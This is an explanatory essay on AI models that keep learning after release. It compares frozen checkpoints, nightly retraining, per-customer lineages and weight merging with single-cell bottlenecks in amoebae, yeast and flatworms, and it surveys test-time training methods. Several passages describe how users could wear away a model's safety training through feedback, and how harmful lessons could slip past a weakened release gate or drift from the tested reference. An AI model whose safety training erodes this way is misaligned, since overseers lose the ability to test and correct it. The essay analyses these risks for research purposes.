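# AI models that keep learning after release, and the loss of the reset between generations

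## What is reset when a new AI model is released, and what continual learning changes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities and behavior depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Developers normally train and test the model, then stop adjusting the weights. The weights stay fixed after release, and conversations with users do not change them. In continual learning, a model keeps changing in lasting ways while people use it.

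Companies have good reasons to want continual learning. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, mentions keeping up with a changing world, specialising for one user and avoiding the cost of retraining from scratch. But most of what anybody knows about a released model's behaviour concerns one fixed set of weights. Once the weights change, nobody can simply assume that thousands of running copies will stay aligned, meaning that they will go on behaving as their developer intended. A stranger question is whether a population of models that changes, keeps its changes and passes them on is undergoing something like evolution.

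### A coding assistant, from training to replacement

A company that builds an assistant for programmers usually trains it in stages that *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment. During pre-training, software adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. It does this by reducing the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The average would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gave each a probability of one half. Fine-tuning makes the same kind of adjustment using pairs of requests and good responses, here programming tasks and sound solutions. In the alignment stage, the company uses people's judgements of the model's answers to adjust the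 weights towards behaviour that people want, such as declining to write malware. All three stages change the same weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that no firewall separates the weights that hold safety training from those that hold skills.

At various points during training, the company saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. It picks one checkpoint, tests it on standard benchmarks, pays people to try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and publishes the results in a document called a model card. It then freezes that checkpoint and loads it onto many machines.

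Each running copy of a model is an instance. Five thousand instances might be at work at once, one repairing payroll software and another writing tests for a game. An instance's output depends on the model's weights (call them θ₀) and the context, which is the text in front of the model at that moment. The context grows as the instance works, but θ₀ stays the same. Suppose the payroll instance works out that the firm's old code stores dates in an unusual order. It can use that fact until the session ends and the company clears the context. The next instance then starts from θ₀ without that fact. This is called a reset, which means discarding what a system learned in use and returning to a saved earlier state.

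Notes and memory files don't change a model's weights, because they are only text saved outside the model and added to the context of later sessions. Each new payroll instance reads the note about dates afresh, and the weights θ₀ stay exactly as the company released them.

Some months later the company trains a successor, tests it and moves every user over. A generation is the period in which all instances run from one released checkpoint, until a successor replaces it. The company may well train the successor partly on records of what the old instances did, but the whole new population still starts from a single file. A bottleneck is a stage at which a whole population starts from a single cell or checkpoint. Animals pass through one whenever a body grows from a fertilised egg.

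### Three things that freezing does at once

Freezing a checkpoint gives the company three benefits. Every instance starts the same, so a flaw found in one is present in all, and one correction covers them all. Anything an instance picks up in use disappears. The company also runs the same model it tested.

Users mostly notice the loss of what they taught a model because they have to explain things like the date format again. The loss also protects them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers in Transformer, points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training by accident. The reset that erases a lesson about payroll also erases the effect of someone coaxing the assistant into writing insecure code.

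A company can give up one of these properties and keep the others, though people talk about "the frozen model" as if the properties were one. The table shows what happens to each under five policies the company in the example could adopt.

| What the company does | All instances start the same | Lessons from use disappear | The running model is the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes one checkpoint and copies it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
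| Trains a version for each customer on files from that customer, tests each version, then freezes it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sends everyone an urgent fix, trained on its own examples, without testing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrains every night on users' sessions and sends out the result only if it passes the tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lets each instance change its own weights and keep the changes | No | No | No |

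The nightly policy is close to what Cursor, which sells a coding tool, already does when it retrains one of its models on its users' sessions. A release gate is the set of tests that an updated checkpoint must pass before it replaces the current one. A "yes" in the last column is only as reliable as that gate, and Chan's slides describe present evaluation methods as too expensive to run continually. A company that updates nightly will therefore be tempted to run a shorter version of the tests it ran at the original release, and a "yes" would then mean less thorough testing than before.

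Even if each night's checkpoint behaves almost exactly like the previous one, the small differences may add up to a large one after a hundred nights. Comparing consecutive checkpoints won't reveal this, so the company has to keep a reference checkpoint, the tested checkpoint with which it compares all later versions. Drift is the accumulated change in behaviour relative to that reference.

Some research models do not fit neatly into the table. While processing one input, they change a subset of their weights, called fast weights, and use them as working memory. If the software then discards those changes, the running model differs from the tested one only until the session ends.

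### What counts as continual learning

The term "continual learning" is older than language models. Chen and colleagues give the standard research definition, in which a model is trained on a sequence of tasks, numbered 1 to T, each with its own training data and its own statistical pattern. The aim is to find a single set of weights θ that minimises the total expected error over all the tasks, which is the sum over t of E[L(f(x; θ), y)], where x is an input from task t, y the right answer, f(x; θ) the model's answer and L a measure of how wrong that answer is. This is difficult because the model learns the tasks one after another. If the company trains its assistant on Python in March and on Rust in April, the April training changes weights that the Python skill relied on, and the skill may collapse. Researchers call this sharp loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

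That definition doesn't involve users, so a developer could meet it by working through all T tasks in-house and then freezing the result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is part of a 2026 series of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, that uses a different definition. (LLM agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools.) In the series, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, meaning while it is at work for users. These can be updates to any lasting part of the system, including memory files, tools and the program that surrounds the model, so the payroll note already qualifies. Below, "continual learning" without a qualifier has the narrower sense of lasting updates to the weights, because those are the updates that could remove the reset.

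The post then places continual learners on three scales. The first is how far updates can move the agent from the checkpoint its developer tested, ranging from bounded to unbounded. The second is how easily a person can read what changed, ranging from legible to inscrutable. A text file sits near the legible end and a weight update usually near the other, although some weight updates may prove interpretable. The third is how widely a lesson spreads, ranging from individual, where it stays with the instance that learned it, to shared among many instances.

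These are matters of degree, and they affect how easily an engineer can correct the coding assistant. If the payroll instance saved a bad lesson in a text file, an engineer can delete the line. If the same lesson went into the weights along with ten thousand others, there is no line to delete, and the surest fix is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which loses the good lessons too. The post rates every risk it discusses as much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable, and it treats opaque memories shared across many instances as a further danger. It also expects sharing to become normal, because agents that learn on the job would waste effort if they could inform one another only through text in their contexts.

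### Three ways to organise the updates

If the company lets the weights change with use, it could keep one shared lineage, a series of checkpoints in which each is made by changing the one before: θ₀ leads to θ₁, θ₁ to θ₂ and so on. The company gathers sessions from all its instances, trains the next checkpoint on them and sends it to everyone. All instances still start the same, and each update is still a bottleneck because the whole population comes from one file. But a harmful lesson that gets through the release gate reaches every instance at once.

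Alternatively, the company could give each customer a separate lineage that never rejoins the others, so that a harmful lesson learned in one would not spread to the rest. Chan's slides describe two hypothetical cases. In one, every company in the Fortune 500 (the largest American firms by revenue) has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In the other, half of all adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. The first case would produce 720,000 new checkpoints a day, and the second would mean billions of lineages. No one could test each of them the way developers test a release today. Running them would also cost more, because a server works most cheaply when many users share the same weights and it can process their requests together.

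When a new model replaces the old one, the changes accumulated in a customer's separate lineage generally can't be transferred, because they were made to the old model's weights and the new model's weights are different. The company then has to repeat the learning from saved records, or the customer loses what the model learned. Text notes can be transferred directly.

A third option is to let instances learn separately for a while and then merge their updates into shared weights. If the company merges by plain averaging, a change that one instance in a thousand made shrinks to a thousandth of its size, while a change that all thousand made keeps its full size. Averaging would therefore seem to filter out oddities and keep whatever many users taught, good or bad, though a change's effect on behaviour need not shrink in proportion to its size. Merging gives the instances a common starting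 point again without a full reset. It also creates a checkpoint that has never run anywhere, so tests of the separate versions cannot establish how it will behave.

Companies may mix these approaches. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* contains a tentative guess that AI companies will keep unbounded learners mostly internal and release frequent snapshots, each tested and frozen. The public would then keep all three benefits of the frozen checkpoint, while the company's staff, and perhaps a few trusted partners, would work with a system that has none of them. But if developers of freely downloadable models release unbounded learners that turn out to be far more capable, commercial developers will have a reason to do the same.

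### When weight-based continual learning might arrive

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect anyone to solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast several months later, according to Transformer. Patel then slightly lengthened his timelines for advanced AI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he took the enormous effort spent making training material by hand as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning.

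Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more hopeful, saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that in 2026 it "gets solved in a satisfying way". In his early 2026 post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche also thought weight-based learning might be closer than most people supposed, though his evidence came from research models far smaller than commercial ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the post's warning that continual learning would break the assumption of frozen weights.

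Amodei and Douglas may have seen results that outsiders have not, but they also work for a company that gains from optimism. More importantly, neither specified in the quoted remarks that continual learning would mean updating a model's weights. Douglas could fairly claim success if notes and long contexts became good enough. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar forecast, that memory files will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

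Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that continual learning needs a separate solution, because he expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models would transform the world even without continual learning.

The researcher Steven Byrnes counters by separating ordinary on-the-job learning from the open-ended kind, in which people invent a field and then build further fields on top of it. He believes language models cannot do the open-ended kind. If they can, he says, their weights would have to change, because centuries of new knowledge would never work purely as text in a context window. An assistant that handles payroll well with good notes would not be evidence against his view, because that is ordinary on-the-job learning.

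Sources also disagree about how serious the main technical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, is. Chan's slides from February 2026 describe it as less of an issue now, because large models have more room and developers can mix old training data in with the new. Transformer calls the problem notoriously tricky and mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), considers it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has an interest in the answer, since he co-founded a laboratory to build agents that learn continuously.

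By late 2026 the clearest statements from a leading laboratory came from Google. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) had proposed a training approach meant to reduce or even avoid forgetting. In June 2026, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) still said that existing models cannot effectively move what they pick up in context into long-term storage. It proposes a scheduled offline phase that writes recent lessons into slower-changing weights and then rehearses on data the model generates. Google Research presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a design that might ship one day. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have announced nothing equivalent. On the public record, Douglas's forecast had not come true in the weight-based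 sense with about a month of 2026 left.

Academic work was moving in the same direction. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a paper of 16 November that has not yet been peer reviewed. A team from six American universities had a model with 27 billion weights directly edit some of them. The team describes the separation between training and use as a limitation of current tools, but in its experiment every session started again from the original weights.

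## What biological experiments show about starting each generation from one cell

Many biologists think that the bottleneck of growing from a single cell is a main reason why the cells of an animal's body cooperate. They have tested the idea on amoebae, moulds, yeast and bacteria, which reproduce fast enough to follow for hundreds of generations in a laboratory. The results mostly support it, but they also show a limit that matters for models that learn in use. Growing from one cell makes a body uniform at the start, but it does not return the body to what its ancestors were.

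### Why a single founding cell limits conflict

Most cells in a body leave no descendants in the next generation. A liver cell dies with the animal, while eggs and sperm pass on the animal's genes. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster and do less of the shared work can therefore spread inside the body and damage it. Biologists call such cells cheaters or defectors, terms that describe their effect and don't imply intent.

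*The Evolution of Multicellularity* (Grosberg and Strathmann, 2007) explains why cheaters do not usually win. Natural selection among cells needs inherited differences to act on, and there are very few when all the cells of a body descend from one recent ancestor. The cells then differ genetically only through new mutations or, more rarely, through infection or fusion with another individual.

Relatedness also affects which traits can spread. Under a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a trait that reduces its bearer's reproduction by c and increases that of others by b can spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between them (1 for clones, about 0 for strangers). Among clones, a gene that makes some cells sterile can spread as soon as b exceeds c. At r = 0.5, b has to be more than twice c, and at r = 0.1, more than ten times c. A newly mutated gene is an exception. Howe, Rink and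 colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* that no other cell in the group carries it, so r is 0 for that gene even though the rest of the DNA matches.

So cheaters will arise now and then, and their fate depends on how the body reproduces. Suppose an organism reproduces without sex, and one in a hundred of its reproductive cells carries a cheating mutation. If each offspring grows from one cell, about one offspring in a hundred consists entirely of mutants and the others contain none. This turns variation within the parent into differences between its offspring. The all-mutant body has no normal cells to exploit, so it works badly and leaves few descendants. Grosberg and Strathmann cite the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, most of whose cheating strains persist only alongside normal strains. If each offspring grew from a clump of a thousand cells instead, nearly every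 clump would contain about ten mutants, which could live off their normal neighbours generation after generation.

### Amoebae and moulds with and without close relatives

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a good test case because its multicellular bodies do not start from one cell. It lives in soil as separate cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of cells crawl together and build a fruiting body, a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About 20% of the cells die to make the stalk, which raises the spores to where passing animals can carry them off. If different strains gather in one fruiting body, a strain gains by forming more than its share of the spores.

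Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann and David Queller bred 24 lines of social amoebae from one ancestral strain in a way that favoured strains that take more than their share of spores. Each round began with a million well-mixed spores, so a new mutant usually landed among normal cells. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) reports that after 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations, 19 of the 24 lines took more than their share of spores when mixed with the ancestor. Strassmann and Queller's slides, *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae*, give 18. On average 31% of the clones in a line, and up to 69%, could no longer build a fruiting body alone. Spore production fell quickly as the share of these clones rose.

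The non-fruiting clones probably spread because of an advantage in the multicellular stage, rather than for some other reason such as being better at eating bacteria. Walker and colleagues tested this by moving nine lines to fresh plates every 48 hours, before any fruiting body could form. After 30 rounds, non-fruiting clones had hardly increased.

The companion experiment did the opposite, forcing 90 lines through a single cell every two days, 70 times over, for nearly a thousand cell generations. Each founding cell was chosen at random, so selection had little chance to favour or remove mutants. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* reports that no line lost the ability to fruit. Ninety lines over 994 generations make about 89,000 opportunities for a loss. When an event never happens in N trials, a common statistical rule puts its rate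 below 3/N with 95% confidence, or here less than about one loss in 30,000 cell generations.

The researchers put their own upper limit into equations from population genetics and calculated that a colony could grow from one cell for 100 generations or more before cheaters became a problem. A hundred doublings would produce about 10³⁰ cells, far more than any animal has, so the result held even for an imaginary colony the size of a blue whale. The university notes that a colony of amoebae that size would not be equivalent to a whale.

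The single-cell lines never formed fruiting bodies during the experiment, so they show only that destructive mutations are rare. The claim that close relatedness keeps them rare under selection rests on the calculation. *Does high relatedness promote cheaterfree multicellularity* tests this claim more directly in groups of social amoebae. Cheating mutants spread when relatedness was low, but not when growth and dispersal kept it high.

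Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, ran the comparison in a mould, *Neurospora crassa*. Its colonies are networks of threads, and when neighbouring colonies fuse, their cell nuclei move about in a shared network. They kept eight lines of a normal strain and eight of a mutant strain that could not fuse. After 31 rounds, spore yield had not significantly changed in the non-fusing lines, but it had fallen in all eight fusing lines, by threefold on average. Each fusing line contained types that produced few spores alone, and most of those types did well when they fused with the ancestor.

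Both the fusing and non-fusing lines passed through single-celled spores at every transfer. This did not protect the fusing lines, because their colonies mixed again straight afterwards. Some non-fusing lines also contained low-yield types, which Bastiaans and colleagues suspect lived on enzymes or other material leaking from their neighbours.

Starting from a single cell also doesn't stop a mutant that exploits strangers but behaves normally among its own kind. Grosberg and Strathmann thought such mutations were less likely than mutations that simply defect. But Walker and colleagues cite a screen of amoeba mutants that identified more than 100 genes whose loss should produce this conditional cheating. The mutants for two of those genes do build normal fruiting bodies on their own.

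### What narrower bottlenecks cost

In *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) tested the theory in yeast they had engineered to form groups in two ways. In "snowflake" yeast, the cells stay attached after they divide, so each cluster is a clone. In "floc" yeast, the cells make a sticky protein and clump with whatever cells are nearby. The team kept 20 populations of each type for 24 weeks. Every day the yeast grew for 24 hours, which favored fast division, and then had to sink quickly through liquid to survive, which favored large groups.

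At the end of the experiment, the team competed one evolved strain from each population against its ancestor. Snowflake yeast had gained 28% in the sinking phase and about 5.5% in growth. Floc yeast had gained 24% in growth (a figure caption gives 30%) and only 3% in sinking, which the team could not distinguish from no gain. Yet when the evolved floc grew alone, it sank twelve times as fast as its ancestor. In competition, floc clumps contained both strains, so an evolved cell that made its clump sink faster also helped its competitors sink. On a scale where 0 means that strains mix at random and 1 means that every group is a clone, floc scored about 0.06 and snowflake yeast scored 1.

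So the way groups formed determined whether selection improved groups or single cells. That is strong evidence for the theory, because the yeasts differed in only two genes. But floc yeast gained 15% in total fitness, while the clonal snowflake yeast gained only 7%. Clonal populations also lost more useful mutations by chance. A rare beneficial mutation is present in only a few snowflake clusters and disappears if those happen not to sink in time, whereas floc cells that carry it join many different groups. Biologists call this kind of chance change genetic drift, which is different from drift in a model's behaviour.

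Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, found another drawback of tight bottlenecks in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. They took the bacteria through ten cycles in which the cells grew in liquid, starved and formed spores, then germinated and preyed on other bacteria. At the end of each cycle they carried over either 1% or 15% of the population. The 1% bottleneck preserved spore formation and improved growth, but predation and germination got worse, even though all four abilities depend on cooperation and the theory might lead one to expect a tighter bottleneck to preserve them all. With the 15% bottleneck, spore formation declined, germination improved, and predation improved in most of the strains tested. Over the whole life cycle, the strains from the 15% bottleneck outcompeted their ancestor, while those from the 1%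 bottleneck only matched it.

Even 1% of the population was about 100,000 cells, so this experiment tests the effect of bottleneck width but can't show what happens when the bottleneck is a single cell. Most of the measurements also came from three clones of one representative population per regime. The experiment still gives a reason not to treat "cooperation" as one quantity that a bottleneck either protects or doesn't.

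### Organisms that mostly do without it

Some organisms last a long time without a strict single-cell stage. Wild *Dictyostelium* cells gather from the surrounding soil, but Howe and colleagues found that those that come together have an average relatedness of 0.98. Strassmann and Queller attribute this partly to sparse populations, in which a cell's neighbours are mostly its own descendants, and partly to surface proteins that cells use to separate themselves from other strains. In more than 2,000 wild clones, the researchers had not found one that could only cheat. Close relatedness seems to be what matters, and starting from a single cell is one way to get it.

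Flatworms are a harder case. One strain of the planarian *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduces only by tearing itself in two, and each piece regrows its missing parts. Kershenbaum, Ireland and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Variation in phenotype, genotype, and somatic diversity among asexual Schmidtea mediterranea planarians* that the strain split from its sexual ancestor about 600,000 years ago, so it may have gone millions of generations without a single-cell stage. Only its stem cells divide, and a torn-off tail inherits many of them.

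The team sequenced worms from four families and found two genetically distinct groups. Each cell has two copies of the genome, so a mutation on one copy in every cell should appear in about half of the copies sequenced. Mutations unique to one group appeared in an average of 16% of copies. If each affected cell carried the mutation on one copy, only about a third of a worm's cells had it, and the worm was a mixture of cell lineages. This group also reproduced more slowly and died more often, but the mixture may not be the cause, because the group had also lost genetic variation across long stretches of its genome.

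Kershenbaum and colleagues tried a few hundred times to start a worm lineage from a single cell, without success. They then destroyed the stem cells of 180 worms with radiation and injected each worm with about 50 cells from a donor. Two worms survived. The team bred their descendants for two and a half years, and the cells within these worms were as mixed as those within untreated worms. About 50 cells seem to have been enough to pass on the mixture.

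Tearing in two may help keep such an animal from filling up with cheating cells. The team followed worms through successive divisions and detected about 111 new mutations per generation, of which only about 9% turned up again in the next. The tail probably receives a small and partly random share of the stem cells, so the split would act as a partial bottleneck. Some of the mutations that vanished may have been sequencing errors, although the team found no sign of this in the types of mutation. Howe and colleagues note that in animals that bud or split, even an occasional sexual generation would make the cells genetically uniform again, and that some species thought to be asexual may have sex unobserved.

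### Why a uniform start is not a return

In the experiment with 90 amoeba lines, no line lost the ability to fruit. However, *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits* (Hall, Fox and colleagues, 2013) compared eight traits in the lines with those of the ancestor and found that six had declined on average. Spores germinated at 0.519 of the ancestral rate, and growth in a liquid medium without bacteria fell to 0.705. None of the 90 lines still matched the ancestor on all eight traits.

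These lines had passed through a single cell 70 times, and each was about as uniform as a population can be. The bottleneck could not repair the founding cell, so any mutation that cell carried was passed to the whole line, even if it had previously been present in only one cell among many. Ten control lines, in which the team moved more cells to each fresh plate, kept germination at 0.987 of the ancestral rate, probably because the cells still varied enough for selection to remove the damaged ones.

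Growth on the bacterial plates stayed at 1.000 in the single-cell lines. This growth was the only one of the eight traits that the cells used in every round, so a mutant that grew badly was less likely to found the next round. Little stopped the decline in traits the cells did not use.

Hall and colleagues could measure all this because they had frozen spores of the original clone at −80°C before they began. Thawing those spores would restore the clone as it was before a thousand generations of change. Another single-cell bottleneck would make the changed line uniform again, but it would not bring back the original.

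### Clearing marks on DNA, and separating eggs from bodies

Mammals do erase some of what their cells acquire, but by a process separate from starting as a single cell. The cells of a body have nearly the same DNA. They become skin or liver partly because chemical marks on the DNA, mainly methyl groups, help keep some genes active and others silent. Cells copy many of these marks when they divide, and the pattern changes with age and circumstance. Soon after fertilisation, the embryo strips most of the marks from the DNA of the egg and sperm, then adds new ones. A more thorough clearing happens later, in the embryonic cells that will give rise to its own eggs or sperm.

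The clearing of marks is incomplete. Certain genes keep a mark that shows which parent they came from until the later round, when the cells erase it and write a new one, and some repeated stretches of DNA keep marks through both rounds. Still, the clearing removes marks that starting from one cell would not, because a founding cell that kept its marks could pass them to the whole body, just as it passes on its mutations. The clearing doesn't change the DNA sequence, so mutations survive it, including those in the genes that carry it out.

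Many animals also keep most changes in the body from reaching the next generation. Early in development, the embryo sets aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, called the germ line. The remaining cells, the soma, build the body and die with it. Because of this separation, a mutation in a skin cell may cause a tumour but cannot normally reach a child, and most cancers die with the animal. Howe and colleagues explain that earlier separation leaves fewer cell divisions in which a cheating mutant can get into the germ line.

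A few cancers outlive their hosts by spreading directly between animals. Grosberg and Strathmann describe a venereal tumour of dogs whose cells all descend from one wolf or dog that lived between 200 and 2,500 years ago. Planarians and many other animals that bud or split also do not set a germ line aside early, and their stem cells can supply both body and offspring.

Separating the germ line early may have mattered more than starting from a single cell for the evolution of complex bodies. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that separate the germ line early have more types of cell, a pattern that comes mainly from animals. A strict single-cell start had no detectable relation to the number of cells or cell types, though it tended to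 occur with early separation. These results are correlations, and the study does not establish whether early separation helps by reducing conflict or by making development more flexible.

### How this compares with a frozen checkpoint

No single mechanism in organisms provides all three benefits of a frozen checkpoint. Growing from one cell gives a body's cells a uniform start, much like the one instances of a model get, but other bodies of the same species grow from other cells. Like nightly retraining of one shared model, a single-cell start provides uniformity but carries old faults forward.

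The barrier between germ line and body is the closest biological match to discarding what instances learn. The clearing of chemical marks is a partial second safeguard for cells that get through. Nothing in an organism checks a new egg against a tested original. Natural selection removes bodies that do badly, but it tests them while they live and compares them with their rivals, so a whole population can change together without being corrected. In this research, the closest match to a reference checkpoint is the tube of ancestral spores in the laboratory freezer.

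All of these experiments concern selection among cells that differ through random mutation and leave different numbers of descendants, not learning. Training doesn't change weights at random. If users taught a thousand instances the same bad habit, the instances could all change in the same direction without competing with each other. Close relatedness among the copies wouldn't prevent this.

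## Test-time training: weights that change during a session and are then discarded

Some research models change part of their weights while they read a text, use the changed weights to predict what comes next, and discard the changes when the text ends, much as most changes in an animal's body are lost when it dies. Researchers call this test-time training, because "test time" means the period when a model is in use.

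Most of this work aims to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. Language models use a mechanism called attention to look back over earlier tokens. In full attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Test-time training can compress the earlier text into a fixed number of weights, which keeps the computation per token constant.

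### One update in small numbers

After each token the model predicts the next one. When the next token arrives, the software measures the error, ℓ, as −log P, just as in pre-training. It then works out the gradient ∇ℓ, which is how fast the error would rise if a weight went up slightly, and moves the weights a step the other way:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

W_{t−1} is the weights before the update, W_t is the weights after it, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Unlike in pre-training, the text is whatever the user supplied. It needs no labels because it already contains the right answers.

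Suppose the coding assistant is reading payroll files in which "date:" always comes before either DD or MM, and a single weight w sets the probability of DD, P(DD) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, DD and MM are equally likely. The first file has DD, so the error is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the gradient is P(DD) − 1, or −0.5. With a learning rate of η = 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and P(DD) rises to 0.62. If DD appears again, the gradient is −0.38, the weight rises to 0.88 and P(DD) rises to 0.71. The assistant has picked up the firm's date order through changes to w, without writing a note.

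The formula makes whatever the text contains more likely, whether or not it is a good example. If the files were full of insecure code, the same updates would make the model more likely to write insecure code.

### Fast weights and slow weights

The weights that change during a session are the fast weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) describes them as memory that belongs to one sequence, meaning one continuous text such as a document or a conversation. The slow weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and they determine how the software builds each update and how the model uses the result.

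Fast weights have starting values, W₀, which the developer sets in training and stores in the checkpoint. When the sequence ends, the software discards the current values and any running totals the update rule kept, and the next sequence begins from W₀. In the example, w goes back to 0 and the assistant again gives DD and MM equal chances. Only the released checkpoint and any text the session produced remain. Because each session changes its own fast weights, a server handling a hundred sessions at once needs a hundred versions of them but only one copy of the slow weights.

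### TTT-E2E: training a model to be updated

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula almost directly. Its method, TTT-E2E, starts from a Transformer, the standard design for language models. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's internal representation separately. TTT-E2E limits attention to roughly the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can use anything older only through its fast weights.

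The fast weights are the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that does not change during use, which protects what the model learned in pre-training. The attention layers stay fixed because updating them made training unstable.

Updating the weights after every token is slow, and a single unusual token can distort them. TTT-E2E instead averages the gradient over about 1,000 tokens before each update, which means 128 updates for the longest texts tested, at 128,000 tokens. The loss is the ordinary next-token error at the output of the whole network. The model also learns from its own writing, with an update after every 1,000 tokens it generates.

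An ordinary model gains little from such updates. In a small experiment with all attention removed, updating a conventionally trained model made it only slightly better than leaving it alone. Conventional training minimises the error of the starting weights, even though those weights will have changed before most of the text arrives. Tandon and colleagues minimised this instead:

L(W₀; X) = (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

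This is the average error over a text X of T tokens when the model updates itself as it reads. For each training text, the software starts from W₀, runs all the updates as it would in use, averages the errors and adjusts W₀ to reduce that average. The updates themselves use gradients, so adjusting W₀ requires gradients of gradients. With this training, the small model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

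In the largest models, which had 3 billion weights and learned from 164 billion tokens, TTT-E2E kept a steady lead over full attention in next-token prediction on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. A model with only the 8,000-token window did worst at that length. The lead was small. With 760 million weights and texts of 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had an error of 2.805 against 2.827 for full attention, which means it gave the correct token about 2% more probability. The lead already existed in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so some of it came from better starting weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest these weights are better because they only need to suit the next batch of tokens, while ordinary weights must be ready for every later token.

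On one Nvidia H100 chip, TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. At 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pre-training, it was 3.4 times slower to train than full attention.

TTT-E2E did badly at recalling exact details. In one test, models had to find a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Full attention found it 99% of the time, TTT-E2E 6%, and the short window alone 7%. The fast weights seem to keep general patterns and lose particulars. The payroll assistant might remember the date order but forget an employee's ID number.

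Tandon and colleagues tested models that had no instruction training or alignment, so their results don't show whether an assistant's trained refusals would last through a long session of updates.

### In-Place TTT: adding fast weights to an existing model

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), by Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University, proposes a way to add fast weights to existing models. The method keeps the attention layers and changes only the last of the three weight matrices in an MLP.

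The first two matrices turn a token into a pattern of activity, z, and the last, W, turns z into an output, Wz. For each token, the software builds a target v from a learned combination of the next few tokens. The loss is −⟨Wz, v⟩, which is low when the output points in the same direction as the target. The gradient of this loss does not contain W, so the update is an addition, W ← W + ηvzᵀ, summed over a chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens. If "date:" produces a similar z in a later chunk, the added term pushes the output towards v, which represents DD in this example.

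Earlier methods usually built the target from the current token. Feng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, such a target has almost no effect on the correct next token's score, while a target built from the next token raises that score and barely affects the others. Plain addition also lets a chip work on many chunks at once and add up the results, whereas each step in TTT-E2E has to wait for the one before.

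The existing model still needs preparation, so the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens. They gave a copy without fast weights the same training and compared the two on RULER, a benchmark for finding and combining information in long texts.

| Length of text (tokens) | Copy without fast weights | With fast weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
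| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |

Feng and colleagues also found gains of two to three points at 64,000 tokens in two larger models. They call the extra overhead of running the method negligible. The method adds to full attention instead of replacing it, so it lacks the speed gain of TTT-E2E.

Other groups have found less benefit. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, report that the in-place method did not improve on the released models on RULER when they matched the data, computing power and placement of the fast weights. Their own variant, TTT-NTP, gained 2.9 to 4.1 points. Feng and colleagues compared against a copy with the same extra training rather than the released models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

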